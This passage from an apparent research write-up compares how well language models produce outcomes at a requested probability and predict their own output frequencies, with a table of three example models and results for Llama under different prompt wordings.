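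| A | 42% | 42% | 12 points | 0 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 0 | 20 points |
| C | 30% | 42% | 12 points | 12 points |

Model A misses the requested probability but correctly predicts how often it will produce each outcome, so it is well calibrated about itself. Model B produces outcomes at exactly the requested probability but can't predict that it will. An ordinary random number generator is a more extreme case, since it can produce heads 30% of the time without making any predictions.

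Model C seems to assume that it will follow the instruction, and so to repeat the requested number as its prediction. A tester who asked only for the prediction might conclude that the model was good at both tasks. If its control were perfect, its prediction would be too, but only because it had repeated the number in the request.

Changing the wording while keeping the requested probability the same can show whether a model predicts its own bias or just repeats the request. Llama's average gap was 25 points when the request mentioned only the probability of 1, and 12 points when it mentioned the probabilities of both outcomes, with 1 first. A model that could predict its own bias should predict different frequencies for the two wordings, whereas one that repeats the request would give the same answer to both.
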